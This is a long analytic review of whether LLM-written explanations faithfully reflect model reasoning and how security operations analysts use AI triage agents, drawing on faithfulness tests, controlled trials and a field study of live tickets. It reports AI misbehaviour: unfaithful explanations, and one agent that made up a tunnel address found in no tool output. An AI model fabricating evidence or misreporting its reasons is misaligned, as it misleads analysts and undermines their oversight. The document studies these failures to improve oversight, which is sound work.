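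*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a ticket note calling the alert suspicious might lead an agent to examine the forwarding rule more closely, and the agent might then base its score on the rule. An explanation that names only the rule would be incomplete, but the reason it gives would be real. That may be enough for some uses, but an SOC that wants to know whether earlier analysts' notes influence its agent needs the explanation to mention them.

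In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning, supporting a different answer than the one the model had reached on its own. They called an output faithful if the argument changed the model's later reasoning or answer and if, both with and without the insertion, the reasoning agreed with the answer or the model explained why it had changed course. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs from 12 open models were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning didn't agree with the answer. Accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness after controlling for model and task.

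A program that calculates the final answer from the listed steps, as in claim-based scoring, guarantees that those steps determine the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested eight models and found that having a tool do the last step nearly eliminated the gap between the answers the intermediate steps implied and the answers the models gave.

### Predicting the verdict on a similar case

Someone who understands why an agent flagged one alert should be better at guessing what it will do with a similar one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure. A second model, the predictor, sees a case, the first model's answer and a slightly different case, and predicts the first model's answer to the different case. It does this once with the first model's explanation and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the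 normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If a predictor is right about 80 of 100 changed alerts without the explanations and 86 with them, its errors fall from 20 to 14, a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. A negative gain would mean that the predictor made more errors with the explanations than without them.

For the sign-in alert, the changed case could be the same two events on an engineer's account. After reading that the country and the rule drove the score, a predictor would expect another high score. In the constructed example, that prediction would be right for the first agent but wrong for the second, which gives the engineer's account 0.30.

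Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee is likely to leave. The paired cases came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, so most of the changes were realistic. Five LLMs served as predictors.

Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5% and an accuracy gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

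Part of the shortfall comes from models answering the same question differently from run to run. A predictor that always knew a model's most common answer would reach an estimated NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the actual 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers without reporting what drove those answers. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. With GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across five model families, a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it, and a small part seems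 to have come from information the model had about itself.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that LLMs have no access to the processes that produce their answers and so are unlikely to report them from genuine introspection. This small advantage is some evidence against a complete lack of access, but it does not resolve their main worry.

The average also covers large differences between subjects, with an NSG of 42.8% for diabetes cases and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The NSG for alert triage could fall anywhere in this range or outside it. Since the predictors were LLMs, the study also doesn't show that a human analyst would learn as much from the explanations.

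### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen et al. (2026) conclude that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that LLMs write about their own answers. Some of their objections apply strongly to security alerts.

Deleting evidence can create a case that would never occur in practice. If a tester removes the sign-in from the logs but leaves the alert about it, the agent might take the gap as a sign that an intruder erased the record, and raise the score. The agent would then be reacting to apparent tampering rather than to the absence of a sign-in. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may refuse to answer when a text looks unnatural, or may exploit hidden patterns in text that another model edited.

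The error would be in the opposite direction for an agent that treats missing records as reassuring. In the traces that Tsegai and colleagues collected, agents dismissed most attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. Deleting almost any evidence could lower such an agent's score, and any evidence the explanation cited would then appear necessary.

Testers can avoid much of this by replacing evidence instead of deleting it. For example, they could change the new country to the employee's home country, or the forwarding rule to a rule that sorts newsletters into a folder. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), which tests explanations by editing a system's input and rerunning the system, recommends marking a test as inconclusive if the edit produces an impossible situation or changes several meaningful things at once. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits in their main tests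 by taking both cases from real datasets.

Redundant evidence can hide what drove the score. Suppose the explanation cites the mail log's record of the forwarding rule, but the alert also mentions the rule. Deleting the log entry leaves the score unchanged, so the entry looks unnecessary even though the rule was the reason for the score. The tester has to remove every mention of the rule.

The necessity test can mislead when two separate facts are each enough for a malicious verdict. If the agent would flag the account for the rule alone or for the new country alone, an explanation that cites only the rule will fail the necessity test, because removing the rule leaves the verdict unchanged. It will pass the sufficiency test, so running both tests distinguishes this case from one where the cited evidence had no influence. The analyst would still want to know about the second reason, because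 clearing up the first would not change the verdict.

A single changed verdict after a deletion may not show that the deleted text drove the original verdict, because models can also change their answers for no meaningful reason. The same input may produce different verdicts on different runs, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough to change a prediction.

Running the agent repeatedly on both versions of the case can show how much of the change is noise. If it calls the original alert malicious in eight of ten runs and the edited alert malicious in six, the difference could easily be chance, but a drop to one in ten almost certainly isn't. Testing the same number of harmless edits, such as reordering unrelated log entries, would show how sensitive the agent is to changes that shouldn't matter.

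Herrewijnen and colleagues' last objection is that a model may ignore the input and rely on prior knowledge. For example, it may still classify a review as positive after a tester has removed every positive word. But they acknowledge that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness if the explanation attributes the answer to those words.

These objections are good reasons to distrust a single deletion on a single alert. Random deletions, realistic replacements and repeated runs address most of them, so the objections are weaker reasons to give up on testing. Kong and colleagues report neither random deletions nor realistic replacements, but they did use settings that reduce variation between runs.

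### Tests on alert investigations

No published study seems to have run sufficiency or necessity tests on full security investigations by an LLM agent. The closest test is in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), which describes a system for handling alerts about possible money laundering. The system gathers customer records, transactions and bank policies, then recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert. The researchers removed an important piece of cited evidence and reran the model. To pass, the model had to stop citing the missing item and adjust its decision or rationale in the expected direction.

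| Version | Citations that refer to real evidence | Score on the removal test |
|---|---|---|
| LLM without evidence retrieval | 62% | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence and required citations | 96% | 0.57 |
| With counterfactual checks added | 98% | 0.76 |

In the second version, nearly every citation was real, but the score on the removal test was still only 0.57. Faithfulness evidently didn't improve as much as grounding did.

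The exact figures deserve little weight. The data were synthetic, and the paper doesn't name the LLMs. Software in the system rejects citations to items that don't exist, which makes the first half of the removal test easy to pass. The paper says that all the LLM versions had this check, but that is hard to reconcile with the first version's 38% rate of invalid citations. The full system also uses similar tests to choose its explanations, which gave it an advantage on this measure.

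A tester in an SOC would first have to decide where to remove the evidence. Removing a record from the stored results and rerunning only the decision agent tests what drove the verdict. Removing it from the SIEM and rerunning the whole investigation lets the agent search elsewhere, so it might find another record of the same event or never look in the right place. The second test is more realistic, but a change in the score is harder to attribute to the missing record.

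AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, would suit the first kind of test because its ledger stores every search result. Its Judge decides the case and writes the reasons in the same call, unlike the system that Kong and colleagues tested. The Judge is also instructed to base its confidence on the quality of the evidence, not on how persuasive the other components' arguments are. A tester could check this by giving the Judge the same ledger with a better-written argument for the same verdict.

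Such a test would cost only about $440. Running each of 200 alerts five times on each of four versions of the evidence (complete, cited only, cited removed, and random records removed) would take 4,000 runs, and a full AIDA investigation costs about $0.11. Rerunning just the Judge would cost less.

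## Controlled experiments with analysts

An explanation can pass every removal test and still not help an analyst, so testing whether it helps requires experiments with analysts.

### What an experiment has to compare

For the sign-in alert, one group of analysts would get only the alert and the logs, a second would also see the score of 0.85, and a third would see both the score and the written explanation. The first group is needed to tell whether the AI helped at all, and the second to tell whether the explanation added anything to the score.

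Some of the AI's verdicts also have to be wrong, and the researchers have to report those cases separately. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, the analysts' average accuracy is

$$A = q\,A_{\text{AI right}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{AI wrong}}$$

Suppose analysts working alone are right about 80% of alerts, and also 80% of the ones the agent gets wrong. The agent is right about 90% of alerts. With its help, the analysts are right about 92% of the alerts it gets right and 40% of the ones it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86.8%, so the agent appears to help, but they catch only half as many of its mistakes as they would alone.

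*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a trial comparing a bare label, an uncalibrated confidence, and a calibrated confidence accompanied by a cost-based recommendation, but its published results come from a simulation. The simulation represented analysts who see only the label by escalating alerts that scored at least 0.5, and analysts who trust a misleading confidence by escalating alerts that scored at least 0.7. The paper reports that the misleading display increased missed attacks. But raising the threshold on the same scores can only increase missed attacks or leave them unchanged, so this result follows from the assumed thresholds and is weak evidence about real analysts.

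### Average gains in earlier trials

The early trials of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an LLM assistant for security staff, mostly produced averages. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft white paper, describes a trial in which people from outside the company, half of them with Copilot, logged into a test environment and did four tasks: summarising an incident, analysing a script, writing an incident report and working out a response.

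Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 security professionals. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* cites company figures that analysts new to the job were 44% more accurate and 26% faster with Security Copilot. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security* cites Microsoft's figures that experienced analysts were 7% more accurate and 22% faster.

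Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran these trials, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Copilot seems to have improved newcomers' accuracy much more than experienced analysts', which makes sense if it supplied knowledge that newcomers lacked. The averages don't show what either group did when Copilot was wrong.

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied written summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Banstola and colleagues, summaries the LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the LLM wrote together could take less effort and be more readable and consistent.

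Working together probably helps because the analyst who edits the draft already knows the incident. An analyst who had looked up the approved trip would notice if a summary of the sign-in alert left it out, whereas a colleague reading the summary on the next shift would not. But more readable and consistent summaries do not necessarily lead to better decisions about alerts.

### A trial with planted mistakes

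*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative trial so far. The trial tested a Microsoft agent that judges emails employees have reported as possible phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, and the 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company.

Each analyst judged 25 real emails as malicious or non-malicious, using screenshots, message text, lists of links and cleaned attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

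- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with a short explanation. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- 59 saw the emails in that same order, but nobody told them about the agent.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some by reversing the verdict on some emails and replacing the explanation with one that fitted the email's content. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Every analyst's queue contained one phishing email with a false "non-malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" and 95% of "non-malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their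 queue.

| Type of email | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without AI | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, agent right: analyst also right | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right: analyst also right | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrong: analyst also wrong | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Phishing, agent wrong: analyst also wrong | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the email as analysts working alone. But the agent helped them recognise harmless emails. Over a queue of 25 emails, these rates work out to about 20.9 correct decisions per analyst with the agent and 17.0 without it. Almost all the gain came from fewer false alarms, about 3.2 per analyst with the agent compared with 7.1 without it. Both groups found about 4.1 of the 5 phishing emails.

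Bono concludes that the analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The evidence for this is weak, because each analyst saw only one false alarm. By a rough calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a 13-point fall to a 25-point rise in the rate at which analysts mistakenly called a false alarm malicious.

The paper's best-known figures are estimates for a different workflow. Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts read only the rest. Bono estimated this workflow's performance by combining the agent's verdicts on the emails it would have closed with the analysts' decisions on the others. If the agent made no mistakes, the F1 score would rise by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93, and analysts would find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. With the planted mistakes and the trial's share of phishing emails, they would find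 3.1 times as many per minute. He attributes 83% of this gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

Microsoft (2026) reports the same 77% figure for this agent and attributes it to "independent randomized controlled studies". If that refers to this trial, "independent" is an overstatement.

Analysts caught 54% of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch these if the product closed them. Bono nevertheless argues that analysts needn't read the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 emails, 1,000 of them phishing, with the same error rates as in the trial. Analysts would have to read the 4,000 emails it cleared to catch about 108 more phishing emails, or one in every 37. That might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a small company.

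The trial can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations. The verdict was on the main screen and the explanation was in a separate file, but every group that saw the verdict also had access to the explanation. The order of the emails may also have mattered, because analysts with the agent came to the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones, when most of what they saw was harmless. Another group had the same order without the verdicts, and its results could have shown how much the order mattered, but the paper doesn't report how that group did on the planted mistakes.

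### Four ways to show the reasons

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four formats for explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format. They classified each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive.

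The confidence display used bars and colours. The written rationale was two or three sentences leading from an observation to a conclusion. The counterfactual showed what would change the recommendation, sometimes with sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar, and the participant could click to read a rationale.

| Measure | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
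|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust scale (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants worked fastest with the written rationales, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took more time and effort. One participant called them "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model."

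The study has no condition without AI. If the participants would have been right 80% of the time on their own, three of the four formats lowered their accuracy. The confidence display is close to showing a score alone, so the written rationales' 6-point lead over it is the study's closest measure of what text adds to a score. With 96 decisions per format, that lead is about six decisions, and the paper doesn't list it among its significant differences.

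The significance test for accuracy also looks too strong for so few decisions. Its *F* statistic, which compares the differences between formats with the unexplained variation, is 18.4. If each answer were independently right or wrong at the reported rates, *F* would be around 3, which is barely significant. It could be higher if participants made mistakes on the same alerts, as they may have, but the paper doesn't report results by alert.

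Rajhans treats a higher score on the trust scale as better "trust calibration". But well-calibrated trust means trusting the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong, and Rajhans doesn't report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. A format that made people trust every recommendation would also get a high score. Rajhans also calls the changed judgements under the hybrid format "justified", although the study measured only whether participants changed their minds, not whether they were right to do so.

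Half of the participants were students, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. She calls her design guidelines preliminary because the sample is small. The hybrid format is still worth testing in a larger trial because it lets analysts skip the text when they don't need it.

### Why analysts accept wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. In their review of research on people and automated aids, Liu and Gao write that explanations can increase over-reliance, even though they may let a reader spot bad reasoning. Explanations reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the case alone.

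A simple calculation shows why this matters to a busy analyst. Let $t_c$ be the time it takes to check an explanation, $t_s$ the time it takes to investigate the alert from scratch, and *r* the share of explanations that pass the check. If she investigates the alert herself whenever an explanation fails, checking saves time only when

$$t_c + (1-r)\,t_s < t_s, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad t_c < r\,t_s$$

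Suppose an investigation takes five minutes, 80% of explanations pass the analyst's check, and she investigates the rest. If a check takes 30 seconds, she spends 90 seconds per alert on average, so she can check carefully and still save time. If a check takes four minutes, she averages five minutes per alert, so the explanation can save her time only if she accepts it without a proper check.

Two explanations for dismissing the sign-in alert could differ in this way:

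> The new rule forwards mail to the employee's second company account. The destination is in the mail log entry for 02:49.

> The activity is consistent with legitimate travel, and the investigation found no signs of compromise.

An analyst can check the destination in one lookup, but checking that there were no signs of compromise would take most of the investigation, because she would have to find out what the agent searched for and whether those searches could have found anything.

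The sample explanations in Bono's paper differ in the same way. The one for a malicious email mentions a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a domain that isn't legitimate, and an analyst can look at the link. The one for a harmless email relies heavily on finding "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". This may partly explain why false "non-malicious" verdicts misled analysts so much. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern among LLMs, which disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. But Bono had also told the analysts that "non-malicious" verdicts were more reliable, which would make them less likely to check those verdicts.

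An explanation can mislead even if it passes an easy check. For example, dismissing the alert would be wrong if a thief also controlled the employee's second account.

### Rules for taking advice, tested on simulated analysts

An analyst doesn't have time to consider every suggestion carefully, so she needs a rule for when to take advice. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested several such rules on simulated analysts, which were programs trained to classify network events from two public datasets. Each program chose which groups of data to look at, such as packet counts, and a classifier returned a label and a confidence score.

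ContextBuddy is an assistant that suggests further data to look at. The programs followed one of four rules:

- ignore all suggestions;
- consider every suggestion;
- accept suggestions at random, half of the time;
- consider a suggestion only when their own confidence is below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.6.

When a program checked a suggestion, it kept the new label only if the classifier assigned higher confidence to it than to the old one.

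On both datasets, programs that considered suggestions only when unsure were significantly more accurate than programs working alone. Accepting suggestions at random also helped, though less reliably. In about 15 cases, a program switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which produced 11 false alarms and 4 missed attacks.

We can infer little about over-reliance in people from these results. The programs don't read explanations or get tired, and ContextBuddy had learned which data to suggest from the same programs it later helped. The rule also depends on the analyst being less confident when she is more likely to be wrong. A program's confidence comes from its classifier, but a new tier-1 analyst may feel sure about alerts she misunderstands.

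Singh and colleagues also ran a small study with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts in each condition. They were right on 65.4% of alerts when they saw all the available data and 86.5% when they saw only the data ContextBuddy had selected, and their average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. When they could switch between the two views, accuracy was again 65.4%. This condition always came last, so fatigue may have contributed.

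Participants had AI-generated explanations in every condition, including the one the paper calls "analyst-only", so the study compares more data with less. ContextBuddy showed evidence for and against each type of event and left the verdict to the participant. This might reduce over-reliance, since there is no recommendation to accept, but the study doesn't compare ContextBuddy with a version that recommends a verdict.

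### Judging the case before seeing the AI's verdict

Another remedy is to have the analyst decide before she sees the AI's verdict. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance, but Singh and colleagues point out that experienced analysts may then ignore good advice.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice at all. It works as follows:

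1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, judges the case and breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this procedure with showing people the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets, none of them from an SOC, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

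Independent judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate of the improvement was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset.

The procedure did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These are the outcomes when the first person and the AI disagreed:

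| | Person reconsiders after seeing the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer agrees with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it, so they rejected good advice as well as bad. The second person had no prior opinion but often made the same mistake as the AI, presumably because some cases are hard for both.

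The researchers' model shows how these rates affect accuracy. Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of a person alone and $p_A$ the accuracy of the AI. Let *T* be the chance of ending up with the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and *R* the chance of rejecting it when only the person was right. If the person and the AI make their mistakes independently, the final accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_A + p_H(1-p_A)\,R + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,T$$

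Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 720, only the AI in 180, only the person in 80, and neither in 20. With the rates in the table, people who see the AI's advice get about 845 cases right. The independent procedure gets about 885 right but needs a second person for 260 cases. It gets about 67 more right where only the AI was right, and about 26 fewer where only the person was.

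Four of the datasets also had versions in which the AI explained its advice. In 16 comparisons using these versions, independent judgement was more accurate in 11, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. All three in which it was less accurate involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, so the second person did little better than chance. Explanations had no consistent effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. Dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone.

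The benefit of a second person depends on how accurate that person is. In the five datasets that allowed this comparison, people with low accuracy did 17 points better when a highly accurate person broke the tie than when they received the AI's advice, but about a point worse when the tie-breaker also had low accuracy. An SOC could have tier-1 analysts judge first and tier-2 analysts break the ties, much as it already escalates difficult alerts.

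Rejecting wrong AI answers less often is a bigger concern in an SOC than in most of these tasks. If the agent dismisses an attack that the first analyst has recognised, the second analyst would side with the agent 53% of the time at the rates in the table. The independent procedure still found a larger share of the positive cases, such as cancers and deepfakes, in all ten datasets, so it doesn't necessarily miss more attacks. An SOC could escalate an alert whenever either the analyst or the agent considers it an attack, which would avoid these misses but cause more false alarms. Berger and colleagues did not test that version. They also calculated the procedure's results by recombining answers people had already given, so nobody worked this way in practice.

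The main practical obstacle is that a person has to judge every case. At one minute each, 24,000 alerts a day would take 400 hours. An SOC could ask for independent judgements only on alerts the agent has escalated, but the analysts would then know the agent's verdict before they started. Mixing in some dismissed alerts, without saying which they are, would hide the verdict and also give the SOC some of the checked dismissals it needs to recalibrate the agent's scores.

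## Field records and interviews: what analysts do with scores and explanations

In a trial, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can plant mistakes. No one knows the right answers for live alerts, but a SOC keeps the report that an analyst files on each one. Comparing that report with the agent's draft shows which parts of the draft the analyst accepted.

### 108 live tickets

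Banstola and colleagues made this comparison at the end of 14 months of fieldwork in their university SOC, which has 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. For the last four months, they let other analysts use their agent on live tickets. A ticket is the SOC's record of an alert and how someone handled it. The managers chose only experienced analysts, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. Using the agent was voluntary.

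Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the agent between late April and the end of July 2026, and two of the analysts ran 81 of those. The agent ended each investigation with a draft report containing its assessment, recommendations and supporting evidence. Two of the researchers then compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. They settled their coding rules on 30 tickets, coded the other 78 independently, and agreed on 99% of the decisions. The study covers verdicts rather than numerical scores, so it can't show how analysts would treat a score like 0.85.

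### Keeping the text without accepting the judgement

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict | 72 (67%) |
| The recommendation | 74 (69%) |

Analysts used the text verbatim on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63, and wrote their own report on 10. On 34 tickets, they deleted the action the agent had proposed and recommended none. In two of these cases, someone had already taken the action. No analyst added an action that the agent hadn't recommended.

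Suppose the agent's draft for the constructed sign-in alert reads:

> The account signed in at 02:40 from a country it had never used. At 02:49, it created a rule that forwards incoming mail. The employee has an approved trip to that country. The logs do not show where the rule sends mail. The verdict is uncertain, and the recommendation is to disable the account.

An analyst who knows that this employee always forwards mail when traveling might file the first three sentences, which are most of the agent's text, but reject its verdict and recommendation and close the ticket as benign. The draft would save the analyst several lookups, but the decision would depend on knowing the employee's habit, which no log contained.

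Banstola and colleagues also gave each ticket a reuse score, which measures how similar the wording of the two reports is. The median was 96.7%. Most analysts either took a draft nearly whole or rewrote it, with 59 tickets scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%. (A report written from scratch still scores around 50%, because it describes the same incident.)

This score is a poor measure of agreement. It comes from a standard text-matching function that compares sets of words and gives the maximum score if every word of one text also appears in the other. Deleting the recommendation, or the sentence about the missing address, may therefore not lower the score. The median score was 94.2% on tickets where analysts deleted the recommendation and 97.2% on the rest.

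A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the analyst disagreed with the draft, either, since analysts may have rewritten some drafts just because they disliked the format. Analysts could write their own instructions for the agent, covering the order of its lookups and the layout of its report. The median score was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that ran under an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% on the 38 that ran under the original ones. It was 94.2% on the 15 tickets that used a version in which the researchers had changed only the layout. The comparison isn't controlled, though, and the keenest users were probably more likely to write their own instructions.

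### Which verdicts analysts changed

The counts in the paper are enough to work out what happened to each type of verdict:

| Agent's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts accepted every benign verdict but only 34 of the 70 others, a difference that the overall agreement rate does not show. The recommendations follow the same pattern because benign drafts propose no action, so analysts had nothing to delete. They kept the recommendation on 36 of the other 70 tickets.

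When analysts changed a verdict, they chose a milder one in 34 of 36 cases, which is unsurprising in an SOC, where nearly all alerts are benign. Their agreement with all 38 benign verdicts is harder to interpret. The agent may have been right every time, or the analysts may have accepted some mistakes. They had read the agent's draft before deciding, and Bono's phishing trial showed that seeing a wrong verdict can lead analysts to miss an attack. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so agreement is weak evidence that the agent was correct, and the 67% agreement rate does not measure its accuracy.

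### Uncertainty that disappears from the record

Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule. It fires when a machine contacts an address in the default format of Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a program on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students also use them for their own projects, which is ordinary on a university network with many student devices. The agent found only an unusual connection, and none of its tools could show how common such connections were.

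The analysts' reasoning is sound as a matter of probability, but it doesn't establish who set up a particular tunnel. On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the ticket as benign. (The paper doesn't say whether these are the same 26 tickets.) The filed report expressed more certainty than the draft, even if the analyst had found no new evidence about that machine.

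This can cause trouble later. If one of the tunnels turned out to belong to an intruder, a colleague reading the old ticket might not be able to tell whether the analyst had asked the device's owner or had relied on what is usual. An SOC that recalibrates its agent on past tickets would also treat the closed ticket as a known benign case. A better closing note would be:

> Closed as benign because students here often use these tunnels. Nobody has confirmed who set up this one.

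An SOC could also give the agent this local knowledge. One analyst told it that no address ending in the university's domain was malicious. Such a rule would prevent many needless warnings, but it would also make the agent dismiss connections to a compromised university server.

### Conflicts and errors

The agent judged seven tickets malicious that the analyst judged benign. The agent was clearly wrong on only one of these, in which it wrongly placed the malware sample on a Windows machine. According to the agent's draft, a search had found no matching program activity on that machine, so an analyst who read the whole draft could have noticed the contradiction without further lookups.

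The other six cases were matters of judgement. Five depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a detection rule that matched malicious traffic. In four of those, the agent called the attempt malicious, while the analyst closed the ticket as benign because the firewall had already blocked the traffic. They may have agreed on every fact but used the labels differently. Yang and colleagues' category of failed attacks would fit these four cases better than either label.

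While investigating a tunnel alert on one ticket, the agent made up a tunnel address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, even though they recorded only one ticket on which an analyst asked the agent to account for its method or source, and only 17 of 108 on which an analyst sent any message after the opening request.

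The researchers compared the drafts with the tool results and found no other invented evidence, so more questions of this kind might not have uncovered much. Their count doesn't include the malware sample, which was in the alert. Missing information was more common. On 12 tickets, the agent's tools failed to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic, and the analyst added the missing details by hand.

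### Why screenshots mattered

At first, the agent reported its lookup results as text. Analysts were reluctant to use these results even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating every query. A language model can write a convincing result for a lookup that never happened, and an analyst can't detect this without doing the lookup herself. In their own reports, the analysts always included screenshots of the pages they had consulted.

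From 28 May, a separate program therefore opened the page behind each lookup and attached an image of it to the draft. The agent's model could only write text, so it couldn't have made them up. Analysts kept at least some of the images on 95 of the 105 later tickets.

Analysts also used the agent far more, running 1.4% of the SOC's tickets (three tickets) through it in the four weeks before the change and 47.9% in the last four weeks of the record. The median reuse score rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the earlier score comes from only three tickets, so Banstola and colleagues rightly treat this as a description rather than a controlled comparison. Other things changed too, as analysts were still getting used to the agent and its use also rose after the researchers introduced the new report layout in July.

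The researchers conclude that an explanation has to be easy to verify before analysts will use it. This fits both their observations and the earlier calculation that checking saves time only when it is much quicker than investigating. But the SOC's reports already needed screenshots, so the images also saved analysts the work of making them. It isn't possible to tell from the study whether analysts used the explanations for this reason or because they were easy to verify.

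A screenshot can prove what a page displayed, but not that the page is relevant. An authentic screenshot of the malware sample's reputation page would have contained no information about the Windows machine.

### How much time the agent saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They had no record of how long tickets took without it, so they asked the analysts:

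| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate for working by hand | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one | 10 minutes per ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, so the working times were probably shorter. Analyst A5's median time was still more than twice the analyst's own estimate for a routine ticket. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and they may have picked the ones it handled well.

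In an earlier test from the same project, the two embedded researchers handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, 2026). The paper reports that the agent reduced handling time by about 40%, but the total times in its table give a reduction of 36%.

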